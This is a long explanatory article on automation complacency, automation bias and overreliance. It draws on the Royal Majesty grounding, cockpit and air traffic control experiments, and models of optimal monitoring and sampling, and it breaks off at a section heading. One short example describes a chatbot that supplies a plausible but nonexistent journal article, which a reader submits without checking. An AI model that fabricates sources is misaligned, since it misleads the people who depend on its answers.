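# Automation bias, automation complacency and overreliance: what the terms mean and how they differ

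## Decision aids, monitoring and the errors at issue

Automation complacency, automation bias and overreliance are terms for mistakes people make with machines that usually work. For example, a pilot may stop watching the autopilot closely, or a driver may follow a navigation app down the wrong road. The terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. Researchers now also apply them to medicine, driving and artificial intelligence. A 1995 shipping accident illustrates how much the three overlap.

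### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the deep-water traffic lane to Boston. Nobody was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings as *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

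The ship took its position from GPS satellites. About an hour after it left port, the GPS antenna cable separated at its connection on the roof of the bridge. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. These estimates did not account for wind or current. The wind was blowing from the east-north-east, and for more than 34 hours the ship drifted slowly west of the track on its screens.

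The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp, and its screen then showed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant that it had no satellite position. But the receiver stood on a chart table behind the main console, and the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002, *On Your Watch*). The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the code that marked the data as invalid, so it went on steering by the estimates. It also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. Both figures were now based on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent.

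The officers had other ways to find out that the ship was off its track. A second receiver, the Loran-C, used radio stations on land, and it showed the ship's true position after the grounding. The second officer testified that he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer said that he had compared the two receivers at five and six o'clock on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship was already off its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, as it would be in harbour; at the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the figures from the GPS, so the chart could not reveal a GPS error.

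On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lane. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, and he assumed the target was the right one. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy in the lane but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights (on radio towers on Nantucket, normally out of sight from the lane) and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

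The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first among the probable causes. It also listed the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It called the officers' monitoring of the GPS "deficient" throughout the voyage and found that the chief officer and the second officer had been biased towards the map on the radar screen. It cited research on automation-induced complacency when discussing the poor monitoring, and research on how automation skews decisions when discussing the bias. The investigators used all three ideas in their account of the accident without needing to define the boundaries between them.

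Lützhöft and Dekker retold the voyage from the crew's side and thought the NTSB had leaned too heavily on the officers' failings. Their main point is that information can be available without being observable. An officer went to the chart table to read a position, and that was what he saw. Someone who thought he knew where he was could find an innocent explanation for every later cue, because radar sometimes misses things and lookouts report everything. On this view, the second officer did not recognise any of the cues as warnings, so he cannot be said to have ignored them.

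The criticism is only partly fair, since the NTSB did name training and design among the causes. Its explanation of the unseen buoy is also strained. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that by reporting the buoy, the second officer may have meant that the ship had passed the buoy's position, but the captain had asked whether he had seen it. Still, the criticism matters for all three terms, because saying that the officers checked too little requires an idea of how much checking would have been enough, and that is much easier to decide after the ship has hit the shoal.

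### Watching a process and taking advice

The officers were using the bridge equipment in two ways, and research on the terms grew up around both.

One is supervisory control, in which a machine runs a process and a person sets it up, watches it and steps in when needed. The autopilot steered and the officers oversaw it. A driver using cruise control does the same on a small scale. The typical failure here is a lapse in watching, and "complacency" was the natural word for it. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in overseeing it.

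The other setting is work with a decision aid, a system that helps a person judge a situation or choose what to do but leaves the decision to them. An aid can alert the person to a problem or recommend a judgement or an action, and many do both. On the Royal Majesty, the position alarm was meant to alert, while the radar map in effect recommended a judgement about where the ship was. Car navigation alerts when it announces a traffic jam and recommends when it proposes a way around it. Research on automation bias developed around such aids.

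Whether a person is monitoring automation or using a decision aid depends on what they are doing at the time, so the same equipment can be used for both. A ship's officer who glances at the radar map to check that the autopilot is working properly is monitoring, but if he uses the map to decide which buoy is on his radar, he is using it as a decision aid.

### Errors, verification, trust and reliance

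A decision aid can fail to give an alert or can make a wrong recommendation. A person relying on it may then miss a problem or follow the wrong recommendation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka calls missing the problem an omission error and following the wrong recommendation a commission error.

An omission error happens when a person fails to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver whose navigation app usually warns of closed roads gets no warning, pays no attention to the roadside notices and ends up at a barrier. The officers on the Royal Majesty made this kind of error because they assumed the GPS was working properly as long as the position alarm did not go off.

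A commission error happens when a person acts on a system's wrong output although evidence against it was available. For example, a driver follows the app's instruction to turn right and passes a no-entry sign. Skitka's definition covers both people who saw the contrary evidence and overrode it and people who never looked for it. It therefore includes both the second officer, who heard about the red lights, and the chief officer, who relied on the map to identify the buoy he had found, although they may well have gone wrong for different reasons.

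Verification means checking a system's output against independent information before accepting it. A driver can verify a navigation app's directions by reading the road signs before turning. Opening the same app on a passenger's phone doesn't verify them, because both phones use the same map. The hourly plots on the ship's chart also failed to provide an independent check.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system or another person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it.

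Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. A driver may think highly of a navigation app but leave it off on the way to work because the route is familiar. Another may think poorly of the app but follow it when lost at night in a strange city. Lee and See note that operators sometimes trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to put oneself at risk by depending on someone. The model in *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects this definition with the view of trust as an attitude. In the model, people weigh their attitude towards a system against the risk they perceive, and this determines how willing they are to depend on it. Under either definition, behaviour alone is not enough to establish trust. The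 conduct of the Royal Majesty's officers shows that they relied on the GPS, but concluding that they also trusted it requires their testimony, which suggests that they did.

### Three further cases

The grounding has so much in it that almost any term will fit some part of it. Three smaller cases make a stricter test.

In one of Skitka's experiments, students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, a stand-in for flying, while they also monitored four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when a gauge went into its red zone and which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss things and that the gauges were always right. On six of 100 events, a gauge went into the red but the aid gave no alert. If the student pressed no button, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six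 events on average, and students without it missed 0.18.

The students with the aid missed some events because of it, which looks like leaving too much to the machine, but over all 100 events they did somewhat better than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94.

In the false mark case, a hospital program marks suspicious spots on scans, and on one scan it marks healthy tissue. The radiologist looks straight at the spot, decides that it is a tumour and orders a biopsy. Without the mark, the same radiologist would have passed the scan as normal. The evidence against the mark was in the image itself, for anyone able to recognise it, so the error did not come from failing to look or to check another instrument. An observer could not easily tell whether the mark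 replaced the radiologist's judgement or changed what the radiologist saw.

In the false citation example, a reader asks a chatbot for a source on a point of history. The chatbot supplies an article with a likely title, a real journal and a plausible author, but the article does not exist. The reader copies the reference into an essay and submits it without searching a library catalogue, which would have taken a minute. The reader asked for an answer and received a false one, written as fluently as the chatbot's correct answers. There was no process to monitor, no alarm that might have sounded, and the reader had no instruments of their own to neglect.

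In the rest of the discussion the three main terms have these meanings:

- Automation complacency: monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, so that one misses its failures or catches them late.
- Automation bias: using an aid's output as a shortcut in place of one's own search for information and one's own weighing of it.
- Overreliance: relying on a system more than its reliability, the stakes and the cost of checking warrant.

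Authors disagree about where the boundaries between these terms lie. The abstract of *Automation* presents the result of Skitka's experiment as evidence that automation bias does not come from a general tendency towards complacency, since students without the aid hardly missed anything. The result does rule out plain inattentiveness, but someone who is complacent about one particular machine would also start watching again once the experimenter took it away. The missed gauge could therefore still be a case of automation complacency as defined here.

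## Automation complacency: too little checking of a system that usually works

In aviation research, "complacency" goes back to a code that analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) use to classify behaviour in incident reports. The system opened in April 1976 and collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else who has seen something unsafe. Its coding manual defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, still opened with that definition.

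The usual citation for the definition is slightly wrong. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote the definition from the manual but cite the system's first quarterly report, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). The word "complacency" does not appear in that report. The report does raise concerns about automation, though, and one of its examples fits the later research well. On 16 May 1976 the computer that processed radar data at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The warning that should have alerted controllers to their frozen display failed too, so the screens went on looking normal.

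The ASRS definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a belief (that the system is fine, held without good grounds) and a behaviour (not watching). An observer can see only the behaviour. Because the definition states only that self-satisfaction "may" lead to this behaviour, a pilot could be complacent for a whole career without missing anything.

Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, questioned in the title of a 1981 conference paper whether the term was "useful for air safety". *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reports that more than half of the 100 experienced airline captains Wiener surveyed named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. The survey shows that pilots found the word natural, but not that they all meant the same thing by it or that what they meant causes accidents.

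*Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reproduces a passage from Wiener's paper that gives some reason for doubt. The passage traces complacency to experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents, and blames it for rushed checklists, poorly watched instruments, shortcuts and bad judgement. With a concept that broad, an investigator could find complacency behind almost any mistake by an experienced crew.

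### Looking for the effect

By the early 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning air traffic control systems in which computers would do most of the routine work and controllers would mainly watch. Thackray and Touchstone (1982) wrote in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists* that complacency was people's most common concern about such systems. They understood it as a feeling of well-being or security that a smoothly running system gives its operator, and they tried to produce it in the laboratory.

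Sixteen experienced controllers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours and pressed a button whenever an aircraft's altitude went out of limits. Eight of them then corrected the altitude themselves. The other eight left the correction to the computer and were told to step in only if it failed, which it never did. The second group took slightly longer to notice the altitude changes, but the difference was not statistically significant. One person in each group missed one change, and nobody else missed any.

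The design could hardly have revealed too little monitoring, because the computer took over only the correcting, and both groups still had to detect every altitude change themselves.

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) also automated part of the monitoring. Forty students monitored 16 aircraft on two flight paths for two hours. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant constantly comparing numbers across the screen. Half the students had an automated aid that announced such pairs with a message. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and told them that catching those was an important part of the job. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end.

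Thackray and Touchstone expected the students with the aid to do worse on those two pairs than students who had never had it. Each group had the same 40 chances to catch a missed pair. The aided students caught 35 and the unaided students caught 36. The researchers concluded that the aid had not made the students less alert, but warned against generalising from two hours in a laboratory to years of work with a system that almost never fails.

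A pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a slow catch counted the same as a quick one, but the aided students were slower at first. They took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first pair the aid missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided students. Some very slow responses raised the aided average, but the difference was significant on a test that allows for this. For the last missed pair, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap had narrowed mostly because the unaided students had slowed down. The definition of complacency used here includes catching a failure late, so by that definition the aided students showed some complacency at the first failure.

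Both groups were equally quick to spot three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude, a simpler event that Thackray and Touchstone used to measure general scanning. The aided students may have kept scanning the display but done less of the comparing that the aid normally did for them.

This set-up might hide a larger effect for several reasons. The students had only one job, so backing up the aid took no attention away from anything else. They knew the backup role was important, and Thackray and Touchstone thought their students tended to take such roles seriously. Ninety seconds is a generous allowance. With only two failures per person, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in detection rates.

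### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with forty people on a simple flight simulation. In the first, each participant had three tasks: using a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervising an automated system that monitored four gauges.

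Occasionally a pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the fault, a red light came on, and the computer reset the pointer within four seconds. When the automation failed, there was no warning and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge before the fault cleared by itself.

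Parasuraman and colleagues had described this first experiment in their 1992 report, which gives the exact reliability levels. Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. At the high level the automation caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent), leaving two for the participant to find, and at the low level it caught nine (56.25 per cent), leaving seven. For 12 of the 24 participants, the automation stayed at one level for the whole two hours, high for six of them and low for the other six. For the remaining 12, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

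The participants whose automation was constant caught 33 per cent of its failures. Those whose automation varied caught 82 per cent.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the gap then widened. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the automation off, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group, even though both groups now had the same job.

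The 1992 report presents evidence against other explanations for the variable group's better monitoring. Response times were the same in both groups, so the constant group did not trade accuracy for speed. Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults by hand during training. The variable group did not do worse at tracking or fuel management. Both groups also faced the same average number of failures over the session, so the variable group was not more alert simply because it had more failures to deal with.

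In the second experiment of 1993, watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was close to perfect whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable, so the pointers were easy enough to see when people had nothing else to do. The absence of competing work is also a good candidate to explain Thackray and Touchstone's result. A difference in reliability is unlikely to account for the different outcomes, because their aid caught 22 of 24 pairs, about 92 per cent, which is close to the high reliability level in the 1993 experiments.

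Within the constant group, people whose automation missed 7 faults in 16 did no better than people whose automation missed 2. The usual picture of complacency, in which people check too little because the system usually works, does not easily explain this, since the first system missed nearly half the faults. With six people at each level the comparison is weak, and a larger experiment might have found a difference. But Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constant reliability would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment: a person forms a fixed view of a device on first meeting it, and each further meeting of the same kind reinforces that view. On this account, people with constant automation decided early how much watching it needed and did not reconsider, while the changes in variable automation kept people from settling on a fixed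 view.

The researchers told both groups to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also that they must supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. Since the instructions were the same, they cannot explain the gap between the groups, but they do make a low level of monitoring look less like negligence.

### From a missed failure to missing monitoring

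Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found no agreed definition of complacency, but it identified three elements that many definitions share: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and this has an observable effect on performance, usually a missed failure or a very late response. Self-satisfaction is not one of these elements, so an anxious operator who has too much to do can be complacent in this sense.

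The first and last elements are clear in the 1993 experiments. Participants had to supervise the automation, and they missed its failures. The researchers did not measure how often participants looked at the gauges, but inferred the poor monitoring from the misses.

That inference is circular when it rests on a single case. An operator misses a failure, an investigator attributes the miss to complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the failure. Some researchers define complacency in a way that includes this circularity. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 people on a similar flight simulation, define automation-induced complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Under that definition, complacency cannot explain why people miss malfunctions, because the term simply means that they miss them.

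People also miss things for reasons unrelated to how often they look. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, points out that detection also depends on how clearly a signal stands out from its background and how much evidence a person wants before responding. So a Miami controller who noticed nothing wrong during those five minutes in 1976 may have been watching the frozen screen the whole time.

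Comparing groups partly avoids the circular reasoning. Both groups in the 1993 experiment saw the same pointers on the same gauges, so the signal was equally clear to everyone. But the constant group may have looked just as often as the other group and wanted stronger evidence before pressing a key.

The response times count somewhat against the idea that people were waiting for stronger evidence, since that would probably have made their responses slower. Looking less often would lower the detection rate without changing response times, which is what happened. Suppose that a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises a fault immediately. Each fault lasts ten seconds, so someone who looks every *T* seconds, where *T* is more than ten, will catch a fraction 10/*T* of them. That is 82 per cent with a glance about every 12 seconds, and 33 per cent with one about every 30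 seconds. In both cases, the faults they catch take five seconds to notice on average, because any fault older than ten seconds has already cleared.

People's real glances are less regular than the calculation assumes, and the calculation shows only that the results are consistent with people looking too little. Direct evidence requires recording where people look, which later researchers did with eye-trackers.

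The variable group detected 82 per cent of the failures without doing worse on the other tasks, which shows that closer monitoring was possible but not that it was required. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that the standard for adequate monitoring should be based on how often an ideal observer would look.

### The folk-model critique

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) sharply criticized the concept in *Human factors and folk models*. They defined a folk model as an everyday explanation that people treat as a scientific one, and complacency was their main example. They argued that folk models swap one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that nobody can prove such models wrong, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

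SKYbrary's list of terms that writers have used to define complacency illustrates the complaint about labels. It includes overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a "low index of suspicion" and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). Self-satisfaction is no easier to identify in a controller's behaviour than complacency, and none of these terms explains how the state arises or why it makes people less watchful.

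This charge succeeds against the ASRS definition. The 1993 experiments do better because they replace the label with a rate of missed failures and show that the rate depends on whether the automation's reliability stays constant and whether the person has other work to do. This provides much of the breakdown that Dekker and Hollnagel ask for. The psychological explanation is weaker. The researchers used the idea of premature cognitive commitment to make a prediction that came true, but they did not measure the commitment itself, so a critic could fairly call it another label until somebody does.

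The experiments show that claims about complacency are more falsifiable than Dekker and Hollnagel's critique allows. Thackray and Touchstone made a specific prediction about aided students in 1989, and it failed. Four years later, Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that constant reliability would make people miss more, and this could easily have failed too, because the two groups might have performed alike. A defender of complacency might still excuse the 1989 result by saying that the students weren't complacent, which is the kind of escape Dekker and Hollnagel object to. Another excuse, that the task was too undemanding, can be tested, and the experiment with the gauges alone tested it.

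None of this defends accident investigators' use of the word "complacency". After the Royal Majesty ran aground, almost no finding about what happened on the bridge could have shown that its officers had not been complacent. If they had checked the Loran-C more often and still run aground, an investigator could have called those checks complacent.

Experiments can't answer the charge of overgeneralising, because they can't control how people use the word "complacency". Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005. The most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", which applied to 75 per cent of them. In one near miss, near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along a line with trains running because they had done the same before lunch without trouble. They agreed afterwards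 that complacency had played a part. They may have been right in the everyday sense, but they were not monitoring automation, so experiments with joysticks and gauges are no evidence about them.

In 2012, the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed that in cases like this investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. Unlike "complacency", this distinction helps investigators choose a remedy, because a warning helps only the people who had not seen the risk.

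Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that human factors researchers should focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Parasuraman and Manzey's three elements largely fit that proposal, since they refer to how often a person checks and what happens as a result, not to the person's feelings. On complacency, at least, the two sides ended up closer than the tone of their dispute suggests.

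In a 2008 reply, *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the three concepts named in the title. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, and that researchers can measure each of them through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings. Complacency is not one of the three, and although trust is close to it, a person can trust a machine and still check it, so evidence that trust is a sound concept does not carry over to complacency. They also insisted that the concepts they defended are distinct from performance, which would not be true of complacency if it were inferred only from missed failures.

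Twenty years after their first paper, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended their criticism to the whole field in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They argue that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts. In their account, it treats variation in how people work as a fault and tries to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. They think variation keeps systems running, because work as people do it always differs from work as planners imagine it. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each operation to follow a patient's blood pressure at all. They also repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that designers automate a task because a machine can do it more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

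The argument also applies to complacency, though that is not its main target. A rule about how often to check a system is also based on work as someone imagined it. An officer who checks less often than the rule requires may be negligent, or may have found that following it leaves no time for the rest of the job. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had made a related objection in 2000, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes. They argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor design.

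The 1993 experiment gives the critics some support, though it does not settle who is to blame when monitoring fails. Participants caught 33 per cent of failures in one condition and 82 per cent in the other, and the researchers had changed only the pattern of the machine's reliability. A low detection rate can therefore reflect the equipment as much as the person watching it. The finding does not offer a practical remedy for cockpits, where nobody would make equipment less predictable to keep the crew alert.

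## How much checking is enough: the optimal-sampling critique

If complacency means monitoring less than some standard requires, researchers need that standard to diagnose it, and the 1993 experiments did not have one. Moray and Inagaki focused on this gap in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), and Moray returned to it in a short paper in 2003. They objected that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures, when even a perfect monitor would miss some. They did not rule out that operators might be complacent.

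### The argument from limited attention

An operator watching several displays can look closely at only one at a time, so while they check one, something could go wrong unnoticed on another.

Other things being equal, operators should check a display less often if it rarely shows a problem than if it often does. Automation that almost never fails therefore needs little checking, and automation that never failed would need none.

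Someone who divided their attention perfectly would therefore usually be looking elsewhere when a very reliable system failed. If the failure was brief and set off no alarm, they would miss it without having done anything wrong.

An operator can therefore miss a failure whether their monitoring is poor or ideal. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) summarise the point in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, writing that complacency implies looking too seldom, not missing signals. To diagnose it, an investigator needs to know how often the operator looked and how often an ideal monitor would have looked.

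Moray named three kinds of monitor on this basis. A complacent monitor looks less often than the ideal, a sceptical one looks more often, and a "eutactic" one looks about as often as they should. (The word comes from the Greek for good order. Bagheri and Jamieson print it as "eutectic", a term from metallurgy.) The labels describe how often someone looks, not how well things turn out. A driver who keeps checking that the cruise control is holding its speed is sceptical, and may catch every fault in it but run into the car in front. A complacent driver may, by luck, avoid an accident for years.

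Reliable systems need few checks only if other things are equal, and with automation they often are not. For example, a system may fail only once in ten years, but that failure may kill everyone aboard.

### What a check is worth

A small calculation shows how reliability, the effort of looking and the harm from a failure combine. The example and its numbers are invented and do not come from Moray and Inagaki. Operations researchers have long studied such problems.

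Suppose that an engineer checks an unattended pump every *T* hours. Each check costs *k*, the pump fails λ times an hour on average, and a failure costs *c* for every hour that it goes undetected. The checks cost *k*/*T* per hour. Since a failure can begin at any moment between two checks, it goes undetected for *T*/2 hours on average, which adds λ*cT*/2 per hour. The total is

cost per hour = *k*/*T* + λ*cT*/2.

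Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*k*/*T*² + λ*c*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*k*/λ*c*).

If a check costs 1, an undetected failure costs 200 an hour and the pump fails on average once every 100 hours (λ = 0.01), the best interval between checks is 1 hour. If the pump fails a hundred times less often, the best interval is 10 hours, so it should get a tenth of the checks. The best interval grows with the square root of the average time between failures.

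With the better pump, each failure goes undetected for five hours on average instead of half an hour. Someone investigating one of these failures would find that the engineer had left a broken pump unchecked for most of a working day, even though the engineer was following the best possible schedule. The total cost has fallen from 2 an hour to 0.2.

The engineer in this example finds every failure eventually. In the laboratory, faults cleared themselves after ten seconds, so people could miss them completely. Suppose the better pump's failures also clear themselves after an hour, and that each one does 200 worth of damage. Never checking then costs 0.02 an hour, while hourly checks cost 1 an hour even before counting any damage. The ideal engineer would therefore never check this pump and would miss every failure.

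The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and known, that checks are evenly spaced and always reveal a failure, and that nothing else would reveal it. The basic version also assumes that damage grows steadily until someone finds the failure, which is often untrue in real cases. A ship that drifts off course, for example, may suffer no damage for hours and then a great deal at once.

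The failure rate is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. An engineer who has seen a pump run for 1,000 hours without trouble has little basis for deciding whether it fails every 1,000 hours or every 10,000. The best checking interval is about three hours in the first case and ten hours in the second, so an engineer could reason perfectly and still check only a third as often as they should.

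### The sampling theorem as a standard

Moray and Inagaki proposed the sampling theorem, from communication engineering, as a standard for how often to check displays with moving pointers. If a signal contains no frequency above *W* cycles per second (its bandwidth, measured in hertz or Hz), 2*W* evenly spaced measurements per second are enough to reconstruct it. If a pointer swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds, an operator therefore needs to look at it every five seconds. Someone who looked only every ten seconds might find the pointer in the same place each time and conclude that it was not moving.

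This standard is attractive because a researcher can calculate it from the display alone, before anything has gone wrong. There was also evidence that people come close to it without being told. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an experiment that John Senders published in 1964. Five undergraduates watched four dials whose pointers moved randomly, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day for 30 days, and Senders filmed their eyes for part of each hour. Glances per second at a dial of bandwidth *W* followed the line 0.05 + 2.44*W* almost perfectly, so the students looked somewhat more often than the theorem required.

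Senders ran further experiments in the 1960s and described them in his 1983 thesis. Five high school students, with at least ten hours of training, watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. Glances again rose with bandwidth, but much less steeply, along the line 0.18 + 0.61*W*, where *W* is the bandwidth in hertz. The line gives 0.47 looks a second at the fastest dial, where the theorem requires 0.96, and 0.20 at the slowest, where it requires 0.06. In Moray's terms, the students were complacent about the fastest dial and sceptical about the slowest.

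One explanation is that the students forgot where the slow pointers were and looked again. Another is that they could see how fast a pointer was moving as well as where it was. An extended version of the theorem shows that an observer who sees both position and speed needs only *W* looks a second. For the fastest dial that is 0.48, almost exactly how often the students looked at it. Whether they were complacent about that dial therefore depends on what the researcher assumes they could see in one glance.

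The theorem also does not fit well with the argument it was meant to support. Someone who looked at every display as often as the theorem requires would miss nothing, so an ideal monitor would miss failures only when the displays together require more looks than a person can make. The theorem also bases the required rate on how fast the pointer moves, so it gives no reason to look less often at reliable automation unless its pointers happen to move slowly.

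### How people actually watch dials

Senders doubted that people looked at fixed intervals. He proposed alternative models in which people looked back sooner at a pointer last seen near its limit, but he could not test them because his equipment did not record the pointers' positions in sync with the eye movements.

Eisma and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, repeated the six-dial experiment with an eye-tracker that could do this. Their 86 students watched seven 90-second videos of six dials and pressed the spacebar when a pointer crossed its limit. On average, glances rose with bandwidth much as they had in Senders's experiment, although the Delft students had practised for only 20 seconds, on a single dial. People therefore probably don't need long training to learn how often to look at each dial.

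They seem instead to respond to what the dials show at the time. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. Rapid movement drew their attention even to dials that usually moved slowly, probably because they noticed it out of the corner of an eye. This is conditional sampling, in which the decision to look depends on the display's current state as well as its average behaviour.

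The layout of the dials also affected how often students looked at each one. When the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, glances rose by 1.00 per second for each additional hertz of bandwidth. In the layout that required the most eye movement, with the fastest dials at the edges, they rose by only 0.44. Glances at the fastest dial fell from 0.55 per second in the first layout to 0.43 in the second, while glances at the slowest dial rose from 0.13 to 0.25.

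When sampling is conditional, the average rate is a poor measure of monitoring. If two people look at a gauge equally often, the one who looks mostly when the pointer is near its limit is monitoring better. Someone who samples this way could also look less often than the theorem requires and still be well calibrated.

The students detected only about half of the crossings, where detection meant pressing a key within half a second. They had no other task and no automation to rely on, so their misses illustrate Moray's warning. If the display had been automated, a researcher who saw only the detection rate might have called them complacent.

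Conditional sampling helps less with the gauges in the 1993 experiment. Faults there occurred at random and the display showed no sign of them beforehand, so a person could only keep looking.

### Bandwidth, cost and value

The sampling theorem has more basic problems as a general standard. Many things operators monitor have no known bandwidth, such as an antenna cable that comes loose once in a ship's life. A pointer on a dial does have one, at least in a laboratory where a researcher has programmed it. Real jobs also rarely have a precise criterion for good performance. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, quoted the engineer Jens Rasmussen on how vague the criterion usually is, two decades before Moray made an optimum the test of complacency.

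The theorem also ignores how much time and effort a look takes and how useful it is. It gives the same sampling rate for a cabin thermometer and an engine temperature gauge if their pointers move equally fast. That rate is the one needed to reconstruct all of a pointer's movement, but an operator usually needs to know only whether the pointer has crossed a limit.

In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings and used the number of looks at each instrument as a measure of its importance. Designers later used the results to decide which instruments to put in the middle of the panel. In 1986, Moray suggested that the pilots might have looked at some instruments more often because their pointers moved faster, not because they were more important. Fitts and colleagues had not recorded the instrument readings, so nobody could test this explanation.

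Some models do include how much the outcomes matter. Jaime Carbonell's 1966 model treats the instruments as a queue for the operator's attention. Each instrument has a risk, which combines the probability that its pointer will cross a limit with how serious the consequences would be. The risk grows the longer the operator looks elsewhere, and the best policy is to look at the instrument with the highest risk. This is much closer to the reasoning in the pump example than the sampling theorem is.

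The best-known later model is SEEV, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2003. The letters stand for salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head must move), expectancy (how often something is likely to change there) and value (how much it matters to notice). Salience, expectancy and value make a look more likely, and effort makes it less likely. SEEV fits the Delft results better than a model based on bandwidth alone, since both movement and layout affected where people looked. But Eisma and colleagues did not vary value or test SEEV against rival models, and they point out that salience is hard to separate from expectancy when fast pointers are also the most eye-catching.

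SEEV predicts where people look, which may not be where they should look, since a flashing light can attract the eye and mean nothing. A standard for where people should look can use SEEV's expectancy and value, along with effort to the extent that it takes time from other work. Salience helps explain why people depart from that standard. Automation's misses, for example, usually give people nothing to look at, unlike its false alarms. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and failed to notice misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms.

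### A standard for the 1993 task

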